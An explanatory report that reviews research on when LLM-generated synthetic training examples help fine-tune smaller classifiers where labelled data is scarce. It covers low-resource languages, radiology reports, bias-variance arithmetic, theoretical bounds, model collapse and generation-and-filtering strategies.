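# When does synthetic data help fine-tuning where labelled data is scarce?

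## Scarce labels and generated examples

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of one task. It often needs hundreds or thousands of examples labelled with the correct answer, and for many tasks nobody has them. One remedy is to have a large language model write the missing examples, then fine-tune a second, usually smaller model on them. Researchers call these examples synthetic, or generated.

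In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort voice assistant requests into ten intents, such as asking about the weather or deleting a calendar entry. They showed a large model ten real Welsh sentences per intent, had it write 100 new ones per intent, and fine-tuned XLM-R, a small multilingual model, on the new sentences alone. With the best of seven prompting strategies, XLM-R scored 77.15 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over four generators from the Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. It scored 91.46 when fine-tuned on 100 real Welsh sentences per intent. The gap was much smaller in English, where XLM-R scored 93.03 with the same strategy and 95.32 with real sentences.

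The wider evidence looks broadly similar. Generated examples tend to help when there are very few real labels, but the benefit levels off as more of them are added, and real labels usually give better results where they can be obtained. The size of the gap varies a good deal with the language, the task and the generator.

### Labels, generators and students

A labelled example is an input together with its correct output, such as a sentence and its intent. The generator is the model that writes new examples, and the student is the model trained on them. A real example comes from people or the world and has a label that a person has checked. A seed is a real example included in the generator's prompt as a pattern. A mixed training set contains both real and generated examples.

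In prompted generation, the label usually comes before the text. For example, a generator is prompted for a request to delete a calendar entry, and any output enters the training set under that label. If the output doesn't match the label, the student model trains on a mislabelled example.

Labels are scarce for different reasons. For many languages, the available datasets are patchy. Anikina and colleagues knew of no unified sentiment dataset covering a wide range of large and small languages, so they combined separate sources into one. The German part is mostly about transport and infrastructure, and the Romanian part is mostly product reviews.

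In medicine, expert time limits labelling. Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) estimate in *RadAnnotate* that labelling one chest radiograph report takes one to three minutes, or 800 to 2,500 expert hours for 50,000 reports. A dataset that looks adequate as a whole can also have few examples of a particular label. Of the roughly 2,425 training sentences in their corpus, 2,033 mention anatomy but only 309 contain an uncertain finding such as "possible edema".

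Labels are even harder to get in contract law. The law students who labelled contracts for *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) first had 70 to 100 hours of training, and three more annotators verified each label. The team conservatively valued the labels on 510 contracts at over $2 million, assuming a rate of $500 an hour.

### Why fine-tune at all

A model that can write Welsh requests can also classify them, so the usual reason to train a student model is cost. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared small fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard English benchmarks. A million requests cost about $5 to $33 with the small models and $192 to $2,702 with the prompted ones. More recently, *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) reported that a thousand decisions cost $0.19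 to $0.38 with a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, if its graphics processor is never idle, and $1.9 to $7.7 with the large model it learned from.

The small models are mostly faster too, though on long film reviews GPT-4o had a lower median response time than two of the three small models that Valdes Gonzalez tested. A small model can also run on a hospital's own machines, so patient records never leave the building. Its behaviour changes only when its owner retrains it, whereas a provider can change a hosted model at any time.

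Neither prompting a large model nor training a small one is clearly more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the best small model on film reviews (96.48 to 94.84) but lower on news topics (91.35 to 94.63). The small models were trained on between 25,000 and 560,000 real labelled examples, which a team with scarce labels doesn't have. At the prices above, ten thousand requests to a prompted model cost between $2 and $27, so a team with that little traffic has no financial reason to train a model.

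### From distorted digits to prompted sentences

Researchers were making training examples out of other examples before language models existed. In the 1990s, those training networks to read handwriting shifted, rotated and stretched their digit images, since a slightly tilted 7 is still a 7. For tables of numbers, a method called SMOTE created new members of a rare class by interpolating between existing ones. Text is harder, because changing one word can change the label. Rule-based methods swapped in synonyms or deleted words at random, and back-translation produced paraphrases by translating a sentence into another language and back. Later models learned the distribution of the data and sampled new items from it. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (Gan and Liu, 2024) treats two kinds of these models, generative adversarial networks and diffusion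 models, as part of the same development. With prompted language models, researchers could ask for a sentence with a given label. *ReGen* (2023) judged the diversity of text from earlier generators unsatisfactory and found no guarantee that the text matched its topic label. The practice spread anyway, and by September 2024 Gan and Liu counted over 1,000 datasets tagged "synthetic" on Hugging Face, a public platform for models and data.

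### Where new information can come from

Ten Welsh sentences contain limited information, so it is not obvious what a student model could gain from 100 generated sentences if they only rearrange those ten.

*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) considers a generator trained only on the real measurements the analyst already has. Its output depends only on those measurements and on random noise, which carries no information about the system under study. By the data processing inequality, no amount of this output can contain more information about the system than the original measurements did. The paper compares this to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. Generated data can still improve an estimate in this setting, because the generator smooths out chance variation in a small sample, but this is a statistical correction that adds no new facts.

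A large language model is in a different position, since its own training ran over a vast amount of other text. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write the difference as one extra term. Let X be the task, D the real examples, Z the trained student and S some outside signal. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between task and student, meaning how much the student's state reveals about the task. Without S, the inequality gives I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D). With S, it becomes

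I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D),

where the last term is whatever S reveals about the task beyond what the real examples already reveal. A fixed teacher model can supply such a signal, and so can a program that checks answers. A model that retrains on its own unchecked output has no S, and its information about the task can only stay level or fall. The formula sets a ceiling and promises nothing below it. In a second version, for training in rounds, Li and colleagues put the student's current state in the place of D, and there the extra term is zero if the signal reveals nothing about the task beyond what that state already reveals.

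Gan and Liu split a generated example into a part due to the prompt and a part due to the generator, and illustrate the split with a simulation. Their target task consists of several clusters of points, and the real sample comes from only some of them. The generator covers all the task's clusters plus a few outside the task. Its output can therefore include points from clusters that the real sample missed, but also points that are off target. Including off-target points is one form of distribution shift, a systematic difference between generated and real data.

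The prompt itself can add information. In the Welsh experiment, ten real sentences per intent gave a score of 68.45, and adding a short written description of each intent raised it to 73.55. A Llama-3 model had drafted those descriptions from ten English examples per intent, so they also drew on some extra real data. For news-style topics whose names are self-explanatory, such as "politics", descriptions made no difference on average.

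Generated examples can also draw on outside text. *SynthesizRR* (2024) put retrieved documents into the prompt and obtained more varied examples and better student models than with a few seed examples alone. The method needs a large body of related text, which a small language may not have, and errors in the documents can pass into the student. New real material of any kind seems valuable. *When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared large training sets of equal size and found that extra real questions helped the student more than extra generated answers to the old questions.

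### Three questions about the same data

"Does synthetic data work?" can mean at least three things: whether adding generated examples to all the real ones improves the student (augmentation), whether generated examples can replace real ones in a training set of the same size (substitution), or whether the student outperforms its generator. Each question requires a different comparison, and the literature often conflates them.

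In an invented example, a team has ten real sentences per intent and generates 100 more for each, a synthetic-to-real ratio of ten to one. The student model then scores 78.

| Question | Student with 10 real + 100 generated | Compared with | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does adding them help? | 78 | 62: student with the 10 real alone | Yes |
| Can they replace real ones? | 78 | 90: student with 110 real | No |
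| Does the student beat the generator? | 78 | 74: generator prompted directly | Yes |

The gain from 62 to 78 matters to a team that cannot afford 110 real sentences per intent, although part of such a gain can come from longer training rather than the new text. A team deciding whether to dismiss its annotators should compare the 78 with the 90.

Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, generated examples in 11 languages with Llama-3 70B and fine-tuned a larger version of XLM-R on them. The fine-tuned model beat Llama by an average of 13 percentage points of accuracy in the low-resource languages, and by five or six in English and German. With up to about 100 training examples, models trained on generated data performed similarly to those trained on human-labelled data. With 400, the models trained on human labels were ahead by as much as ten points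 in low- and medium-resource languages.

The student's lead over the generator, Llama-3 70B, may come partly from real examples. The prompts that produced the training data contained ten real examples per label, but Llama-3 70B was given none when it classified. Including those examples in its classification prompt would make the comparison fairer. On sentiment, students fine-tuned on generated data did not beat Llama-3 70B even when it classified without examples.

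*RadAnnotate* tests generated reports both as a replacement for expert-labelled reports and as an addition to them, with Mixtral-8x7B as generator and Qwen2.5-7B as student. Students trained only on generated reports came within one to two F1 points of students trained on expert labels. In a low-resource test, adding generated reports to 50 real ones raised F1 on uncertain findings from 0.61 to 0.70. But the generation pipeline took its keywords from the whole training corpus and its seeds from expert-labelled reports. The generated text may therefore carry more real information than 50 reports contain, and a hospital with only 50 might see a smaller gain.

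### Scoring the student

Plain accuracy misleads when one class is rare. In the contract dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues, the passages relevant to any one label make up about 0.25% of a contract on average, so a model that highlighted nothing would be right about 99.75% of the text and useless to a lawyer. F1 avoids this by combining two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds:

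F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If ten messages ask to cancel an appointment and the model flags eight messages, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. Some papers multiply the result by 100. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Test loss is a finer measure than F1, and lower is better. For a classifier, it is typically the average of −ln p over the test examples, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. A student that gives the correct intent a probability of 60% instead of 90% still picks it, so F1 stays the same, but the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

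Either score means little unless the test examples are real. Test sentences from the same generator would share its phrasing and mistakes, so a student could do well on them and still fail on sentences from Welsh speakers. The comparison must also exclude seeds and close copies of test items. Shetty and colleagues removed generated reports that exactly matched an expert-labelled one and looked for near-duplicates.

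Setting aside a real test set uses up labels, which is a problem when there are ten per class. Anikina and colleagues could test properly because they simulated scarcity by limiting the data given to the generator, and still had the benchmarks' own test data. A team with a real shortage has no such reserve, and even published results can rest on little test data. For uncertain findings, Shetty and colleagues had at most 52 test sentences, so the rise from 0.61 to 0.70 depends on a handful of phrases.

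## Why generated examples first help and then hurt

A student model trained on ten sentences per intent learns their incidental patterns. Adding generated sentences dilutes those patterns, but generated sentences have patterns of their own, such as more polite wording than real users use, and the student learns those too. Whether adding them helps depends on how many real examples there are, how many generated ones are added and how much the two differ. All three factors matter even when the task is only to estimate an average.

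### Estimating an average

Suppose a shop wants to know the average rating its customers would give a product. It has N real ratings with variance s². A language model generates M more with the same variance, but they are too high by b on average. The shop takes the mean of all N + M ratings.

The expected squared error of that mean has two parts. Variance is the part due to chance, since another sample of customers would have given another mean. Averaging N + M independent ratings reduces it to s²/(N+M). Bias is the part that stays the same however often the shop repeats the exercise. Generated ratings make up a share M/(N+M) of the pool, so they push the mean up by Mb/(N+M). Together:

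expected squared error = s²/(N+M) + (Mb/(N+M))².

With s² = 1 and b = 0.2, the error is:

| Generated ratings (M) | 10 real | 20 real | 200 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 13 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.0048 |
| 33 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.0051 |
| 200 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.0125 |
| unlimited | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.0400 |

The generator is equally biased in every column. With 20 real ratings, the error is lowest at about 33 generated ratings, then rises towards b², or 0.040, as more are added. Even an unlimited number of generated ratings gives a lower error than none. With 200 real ratings, the best number is about 13, which barely reduces the error, while adding 200 generated ratings more than doubles it.

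If p is the generated share, M/(N+M), the error is (1−p)s²/N + p²b². As p rises, the variance falls at a constant rate, while the squared bias grows slowly at first and then faster. A small enough amount of generated data therefore always helps here, although when b is large that amount may be less than one rating. The error is lowest at p = s²/(2Nb²). When N is below s²/(2b²), which is 12.5 in this example, that formula gives a share above 1, so every further generated rating lowers the error.

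Pecher and colleagues found that human labels outperform generated ones only in larger training sets, which fits the same arithmetic. Chance error shrinks as either kind of set grows, but the mismatch remains in the generated set.

### Keeping the two sources apart

Pooling weights each source by its size. The shop could instead average the two sources separately and choose a weight w for the generated average. With unlimited generated ratings, the error is then (1−w)²s²/N + w²b². For 20 real ratings, the best weight is about 0.56 and the error is about 0.022, well below the 0.034 of the best pool. For 200, the best weight is 0.11 and the error is 0.0044. If the shop sets the weight correctly, extra generated ratings can no longer hurt. The equivalent in fine-tuning is to multiply the loss on generated examples by a constant.

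But the right weight depends on b, which the shop can only estimate by comparing the generated average with its own real one. With 20 ratings, the real average has a standard error of 0.22, which is larger than the bias the shop is trying to detect. A team with fewer labels has more to gain from generated data, but it also has more trouble measuring what is wrong with that data.

Training order offers another way to separate the sources. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analysed a student that trains first on generated examples and then on real ones. In their simplest case the student is a single number that starts some distance from the truth. The generated stage helps exactly when

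b² + s²/M < (starting error)²,

where s² is now the noise in the generated labels. With b = 0.2 and s² = 1, a student that starts 0.3 away from the truth needs more than 20 generated examples before it benefits. A student that starts 0.2 away or closer cannot benefit from any number of them. If this carries over to language models, a student whose earlier training already suits the task has less to gain from the same generator. The real examples in the second stage then shrink whatever difference the first stage made, good or bad, so a short second stage preserves more of both.

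### Generated data as a regulariser

Fine-tuning adjusts millions of numbers at once, and no exact formula covers it. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, derived an approximate one by treating generated data as a regulariser. A regulariser is a term in the training objective that pulls a model towards some default, so that it fits less of the noise in a small sample. The usual default is a function close to zero. Here it is whatever pattern the generator's output follows. The student minimises a mixed loss:

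(1−λ) × average loss on the real examples + λ × expected loss on generated examples.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and λ/(1−λ) corresponds to the synthetic-to-real ratio M/N. The second term is an average over everything the generator could produce, so the theory doesn't account for the noise in any particular batch.

Shidani and colleagues made this simplification because textbook bounds for pooled data are always lowest with either no generated data or an unlimited amount. These bounds add a chance error, which falls with the square root of the sample size, to a mismatch that isn't squared. In the ratings example, minimising such a bound would mean using unlimited generated data for the shop with 20 real ratings and none for the shop with 200, whereas the best values are 33 and 13.

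The paper's main theorem bounds the student's expected error on real data by three terms, up to constant factors. The first is the lowest error that any model of the chosen kind could reach. The second is λ times the distance between the real and generated distributions. The third is (1−λ) times a quantity that depends on the student's stability, meaning how little its predictions change if someone swaps one real example for another. More real examples make the student more stable. So does a larger λ, because it puts more weight on the generated part of the loss, which the swap doesn't change.

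The distance in the theorem is the Wasserstein distance. If every real image is paired with a generated one so that the partners are as alike as possible overall, the distance is the typical gap within the pairs. If it is zero, the bound is lowest at λ = 1, so a team should generate as much as it can. Otherwise the bound falls and then rises as λ grows. The theorem holds only when there are enough real examples and the distance is small enough, so it may not apply when real examples are scarce.

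For kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to the training points, they also derived the best number of generated examples:

M* ≍ (1 + σ²/D)^a × N^(1−a), where a = 4r/(16r+1).

Here σ² is the noise in the real labels, D measures the discrepancy between the true function and the generator's, r describes how smooth the problem is, and ≍ means "equal up to a constant factor". The exponent a always lies between 0.22 and 0.25. Noisier real labels and a better generator both raise M*. More real data raises it too, but less than proportionally, so sixteen times as many real examples roughly halve the best ratio of generated to real examples. In the ratings example the best number instead fell, from 33 to 13, but in both models the best ratio should shrink as real data accumulates.

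### Brain scans and small photographs

Shidani and colleagues tested the prediction on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, where the task is to outline the lesions caused by the disease. The student trained on 100 real scans, or about 4,500 image slices, from the research company NeuroRx, and the team measured its loss on 20 others. The generator was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. It received a map of tissues and lesions and generated a matching slice, so the label came before the image, much as in prompted text generation. The team added between 0.25 and 8 generated slices for each real one.

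More real scans lowered the loss throughout, while generated slices lowered it at first and then raised it, with the best ratio near 2. The team then made the generator worse by stopping it 50, 150 or 300 steps before the end of its 600 denoising steps. As the images got noisier, the curve bent more sharply, the best ratio fell and the lowest loss rose. These results match the theory and held up when the team repeated the runs with three random seeds.

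Only the student was short of data. The generator had trained on the rest of the NeuroRx scans, which are part of a collection of over 200,000 scans from two companies. A hospital with 100 scans could not build such a generator itself, so the result applies to teams that can use one trained elsewhere.

In another test, the real training scans came from the second company, MIAC, while the validation scans still came from NeuroRx. The bound for this case includes λ times the generator's distance from the target data plus (1−λ) times the real training data's distance from it, so the best mix favours whichever source is closer. Clean slices from the NeuroRx generator helped considerably, but when the slices were taken 300 steps early, adding more MIAC scans instead could work better. Real data from a different source also differs from the target data, and a good generator's output can differ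 less.

The second dataset was CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The student had 500 real images, and the generator, again a diffusion model, had trained on a separate and much larger set. With the best generator, accuracy kept rising as generated images were added. With noisier generators, the gains tapered off or reversed. The expected downturn for the best generator may lie beyond the tested range. The upper end of that range is unclear because the paper gives the highest ratio as 5 in one place and 9 in another. Results for individual classes were less consistent, and Shidani and colleagues infer that the generator produces better images of some classes than others.

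### Can the formula choose the ratio?

A formula that reliably predicted the best ratio would save a lot of computing. Training the brain-scan student on eight mixtures took about 222 GPU-hours, and a team that knew the ratio in advance would need only one of those runs.

To apply their formula, Shidani and colleagues estimated the discrepancy D by comparing how real and generated images divide their energy between coarse and fine detail. The formula predicted a best ratio of 1.958 from the raw pixel values, very close to the observed 2, but predicted 0.12 when the pixel values were rescaled to unit variance, a routine step in machine learning.

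Rescaling pixels doesn't change what the scans show, so it shouldn't change how many generated scans to add. If the shop counted its ratings in half-stars, s² and b² would both grow fourfold and the best M would stay the same. The brain-scan calculation evidently doesn't keep noise and discrepancy on a common scale. Shidani and colleagues name this sensitivity to pixel scale as a limitation. It weakens the match with the observed ratio, since nothing in the theory favours raw pixels. The predicted ratio also changes by a factor of about 2.5 if N counts 100 scans instead of 4,500 slices.

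A deeper problem is that the formula minimises an upper bound on the error, and the ratio that minimises the bound may not be the one that minimises the error itself. The kernel regression bound goes to infinity as the ratio of generated to real examples approaches zero, although a student trained on real data alone can have an ordinary error. The formula therefore never gives a ratio of zero, even when leaving generated data out would be best. However bad the generator is, the formula still calls for about a third as many generated examples as real ones when N is 100, up to the unknown constant.

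The formula did better in a simulation with 15 data points and a known true function, where the predicted optimum was close to the measured one. Real tasks don't have a known true function, so the paper's advice to add one to two generated examples per real one rests mainly on the experiments, which cover only images.

### A bound for a handful of examples

In *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025) study what makes a generated image useful when a classifier has only a few real ones. They divide the space of possible images into regions and consider only those that contain real examples. Their bound on the real-world error grows with two quantities in each region: how far the classifier's outputs for generated images are from its outputs for real ones, and how much its outputs vary within the region. The bound also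 includes the classifier's average loss on generated data and a correction for regions where generated images are over- or under-represented.

Closeness here means similarity between the student's outputs, whereas the Wasserstein distance compares the images themselves. A cartoonish picture of a dog may be useful even if it looks nothing like a photograph, as long as the student's outputs for the two are similar and it classifies generated images well. The gap can therefore shrink during training even if the images don't change.

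This bound has no best ratio. As the number of generated images increases, one sampling term shrinks toward zero and no other term has to grow, which Nguyen and colleagues read as support for generating more. But the bound takes the trained student as given, so it doesn't account for how adding many generated images changes which student the training produces. That change causes the harm in the ratings example.

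The bound is also very loose when real data is most scarce. One of its terms is at least the largest possible loss times √(2K ln 2 / n), where K is the number of regions and n is the number of real examples. With one real example per region, this term alone is 1.18 times the largest possible loss, so the bound rules out almost nothing. With 16 per region, the factor drops to 0.29. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the looseness in the one-example case. Their theory is more useful for deciding what to generate, namely examples close to the real ones and varied enough to keep the student's outputs steady around them.

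### Model collapse

So far, this report has covered a single round in which a generator writes examples and a student learns from them. Model collapse, the best-known warning about synthetic data, originally referred to a repeated loop. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a first generative model trained on real data and later models each trained partly or wholly on the previous model's output, with performance declining over the generations.

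In the ratings example, this can happen even without any bias. Suppose the shop averages its 20 real ratings, has a program generate 20 new ones centred on that average, discards the old ones and averages again. Each round adds 0.05 to the expected squared error, which grows from 0.05 to 0.50 after nine rounds. If the shop instead keeps all earlier ratings and adds 20 generated ones each round, each new batch moves the average less than the one before. The error is then 0.077 after nine rounds and levels off near 0.082. It never drops below the original 0.05, because the program has no information about customers beyond what the shop gave it.

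Rare cases disappear first. A phrase that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If each round of training replaces the old data with newly generated examples, a phrase that has disappeared cannot come back.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) drew the same contrast for generative models and found that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that the real share still shrinks towards zero when data accumulates. Keeping that share above some minimum is therefore not necessary for stability, though it is sufficient under certain conditions. In the stricter statistical model of *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse, and mixing in real data helps only if the amount of synthetic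 data is chosen carefully.

Fine-tuning a student once on the output of a separate large model doesn't create this loop. The large model brings in outside information, and its mistakes pass to the student only once, so they don't compound. The ordinary bias b remains. The loop would start if the student were used to generate the next training set.

### Do small synthetic shares already do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that a single round is enough, and that a synthetic share of 1% can cause collapse. They use the word for something milder than a model that produces gibberish: beyond some point, larger training sets stop improving the result. For linear regression with d input variables and n training examples, of which a share p is synthetic, they derive

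error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the label noise and c² measures the mismatch between the synthetic and real labelling rules. This is the ratings formula with the generated share held fixed. As n grows, the first term vanishes and the second remains.

How much that matters depends on the dataset's size. For the ratings, a 1% share leaves a floor of 0.000004, which equals the chance error only once the pool holds 250,000 ratings. Below that size, collecting more data still helps far more than removing the generated 1%. Dohmatob and colleagues also study substitution, whereas a team with few labels usually wants augmentation. In the ratings example, adding a 1% share lowers the error until there are about 2,500 real ratings. But such a team is more likely to use a 90% share, which leaves a floor of 0.032, and that can easily matter.

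In their analysis, weighting the sources doesn't remove the problem, because the best weight on synthetic data approaches zero as real data becomes plentiful. The best w for the ratings behaves the same way. Li and Zou found the same floor when a student model trains on a shuffled mixture, but showed that it disappears if the student trains on the synthetic examples before the real ones. In their simulations with up to 50,000 examples, performance levelled off with mixed training but kept improving with two-stage training.

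The experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues give clearer evidence of the floor for images than for text. A small network trained on handwritten digits plateaued, and it did so earlier when the synthetic share was larger. When GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on simple children's stories, moderate synthetic shares slowed its improvement. The team expects a plateau there at larger scale but did not observe one.

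Studies of pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text, have mostly found gradual effects. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) trained a model of 237 million parameters on mixtures of human and synthetic text. The model's average score on six tasks was 33.59 with 25% synthetic text, 33.25 with 50% and 32.68 with only synthetic text. These differences are small, since the standard error on most of the individual tasks is about one point. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports results within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of the training data was synthetic.

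The kind of synthetic text seems to matter more than whether any is present. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) responds to the 1% claim and found that one round of training on synthetic data did not necessarily degrade performance. Most of the benefits came from rephrasing existing text. Newly written textbook-style material often did harm, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text, and especially when the total amount of data was small. In the formula, rephrased text probably has a smaller b, because its content comes from real documents. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise associates collapse mainly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and says that filtering and mixing in human data largely avoid it.

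The sources also disagree about model size. In theoretical work by Dohmatob and colleagues and by Li and Zou, larger models can suffer more from mismatched data because they have the capacity to learn the mismatch in detail. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* found that larger models tolerated about twice the synthetic share for the same loss of performance. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory allows for both outcomes, because collapse can be less severe in a model that is large enough relative to its training set, though size cannot prevent it entirely.

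## How labelled examples are generated and filtered

The generator's bias was a fixed number in the ratings example, but in practice it depends on the prompt, the material in it and which outputs the team discards.

### One label, step by step

Suppose the team with the Welsh voice assistant needs more requests to delete a calendar entry. It writes a prompt that names the label, describes it and shows some real seeds. In English, the prompt might read:

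> The label calendar_remove means the user wants to cancel one event, or every event, in a calendar. Here are ten real requests: "remove stand-up on friday at ten am", "cancel my dentist appointment" (and eight more). Write ten new requests with the same purpose. Vary the wording, the event and the time.

The description defines the label, and the seeds show how long real requests are and how people phrase them. The generator then produces its answer word by word. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. *Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Kaddour and Liu, 2023) reports that a temperature of 0.8 worked best for writing new examples, because the output varied more, and 0.1 worked best for labelling existing text.

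Three of the ten outputs might be "delete tomorrow's lunch with Nia", "remove stand-up on friday at 10 am" and "what's on my calendar on friday". Only the lunch request is useful, because the stand-up request almost repeats a seed example and the question about Friday belongs under another label.

Whether duplicate removal catches the stand-up request depends on how it measures similarity. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that checks for identical texts, shared three-character sequences, and similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The stand-up request and its seed share 28 of their 37 distinct three-character sequences, a similarity of 0.76. The library's default threshold is 0.85, so the three-character check alone would keep the copy. *CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2025)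 compares shared words instead, and its measure would remove the copy at the same threshold. But it would also treat "cancel my dentist appointment" and "move my dentist appointment" as duplicates, although they need different labels.

Finally, a judge model checks each remaining sentence against the label's description and rejects those that don't fit. Anikina and colleagues had each generator judge its own output. Many rejected sentences were related to the label without expressing it, such as one about travel expenses under the topic "travel". Others were ungrammatical or in the wrong language. The team repeated these steps until it had enough accepted sentences for every label.

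### Writing, labelling or paraphrasing

A team can also have a model label existing text, or reword examples that already have labels. Each method invites different errors:

| Method | Typical errors |
|---|---|
| Write text for a given label | Text that doesn't fit the label; few unusual phrasings |
| Label existing text | Wrong labels; few examples of rare labels |
| Paraphrase a labelled example | Near-copies; a changed detail that changes the label |

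Generators tend to produce common phrasings, so their text contains little dialect and few slips of the tongue or roundabout requests. Existing text already contains these, but the team may not have enough of it. Paraphrasing seed examples usually preserves their labels, but ten seeds provide only ten situations to reword. For question-and-answer data, Scale AI's *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for Fine-Tuning LLMs* similarly distinguishes new answers to existing questions, rephrased questions and entirely new questions.

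Kaddour and Liu compared writing with labelling. Their generator, GPT-NeoX, had 20 billion parameters. It either wrote new examples or labelled texts from the rest of the benchmark's training set. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model, on the result together with a few real examples. The table gives its accuracy on the benchmarks' development sets:

| Task | Real examples | Real only | With written examples | With labelled texts | Full real training set |
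|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 125 | 60.7 | 66.8 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a paragraph | 94 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 85.1 |
| SLURP: requests to a home assistant | 115 | 42.3 | 54.6 | 76.1 | 88.6 |

Labelling existing texts scored 11 to 22 points higher than writing new examples, but the two methods added the same number of examples, about 2,000, only on RTE. On SLURP there were three times as many labelled texts as written ones. The labelled texts also came from the benchmark, so they probably matched the test inputs better than text a team finds elsewhere. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, written examples did slightly better when 5% of the real data was available (72.9 to 71.5), even though there were far fewer of them.

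The two methods also work well together. In a dialogue task, a half-and-half mixture scored 39.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The same number of labelled texts scored 39.6, and written examples alone scored 37.0. A team with some unlabelled text can therefore make up the rest with written examples and lose little quality.

Before generating examples with GPT-NeoX, Kaddour and Liu fine-tuned it on instruction-following data and on the few real examples. Fine-tuning can use all the real examples to bring the generator's output closer to the real data, whereas a prompt has room for only some of them. In the dialogue task, student models performed better when trained on output from the fine-tuned GPT-NeoX than from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters. But the main experiments compare students with and without the generated data, so they don't show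 how much the generator's own fine-tuning contributed. Fine-tuning a large generator takes a lot of compute, and with so few examples the generator may memorise them.

### Seven strategies in eleven languages

Anikina and colleagues left their generators unchanged and varied only the prompt and the filtering. Besides the ten intents, they tested seven topics, such as health and sports, and positive or negative sentiment. The generators were Gemma-3 with 4 and 27 billion parameters and Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion. As in the Welsh experiment, XLM-R trained on 100 examples per label, either generated or real. Strategies with seeds used ten per label, in English or in the target language. These are the average F1 scores over all languages and generators:

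| Training data | Intents | Topics | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples | 92.8 | 84.0 | 78.3 |
| Description only | 82.5 | 69.6 | 64.4 |
| English seeds + description | 83.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 |
| English seeds + judge | 84.8 | 73.7 | 66.0 |
| Target-language seeds | 85.3 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| Target-language seeds + description | 87.2 | 72.1 | 68.8 |
| Target-language seeds + judge | 86.7 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
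| Target-language seeds + description + judge | 87.7 | 73.0 | 68.6 |

Even the best strategy fell short of real data by 5 points on intents, 10 on topics and 7 on sentiment. Target-language seeds plus a judge were the safest choice across the three tasks. English seeds were better than none for teams without target-language examples, and on topics they did almost as well as target-language seeds.

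Adding a description to a method that already used seeds and a judge helped on intents but lowered the sentiment score by three points. The sentiment descriptions, also based on English examples, may have been too specific. The one for negative texts mentions work, relationships and personal struggles, which are unlikely subjects for a Romanian product review.

The averages hide large differences between languages. With target-language seeds and a judge, the student fell short of real data by this many points:

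| Language | Intents | Topics | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 19.4 | 10.8 | 4.4 |
| Swahili | 10.6 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Azerbaijani | 7.1 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Indonesian | 1.7 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| English | 3.0 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| German | 3.4 | 8.8 | −1.0 |

Adding a description narrowed the Welsh gap on intents to 14.3 points, still the largest of any language. The small Welsh gap on sentiment doesn't show that the generators did well, because even real data scored only 58.8, and guessing between the two labels would score about 50. Averaged over the three tasks, the gap was larger in Swahili (12.9 points) than in Welsh (11.5), although the study classes Swahili as a mid-resource language.

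The gap on topics is more than 10 points even in English, so a generator's weakness in a language cannot fully explain it. Topic boundaries are partly a matter of convention. This dataset labels a sentence about cruise ships in the Galapagos as travel, but it could as easily be geography, and a generator with ten seeds may separate the two topics differently. In Welsh and Azerbaijani, the only languages where the team varied the number of examples, scores levelled off at around 50 to 60 generated examples per label, while adding more real examples generally kept helping.

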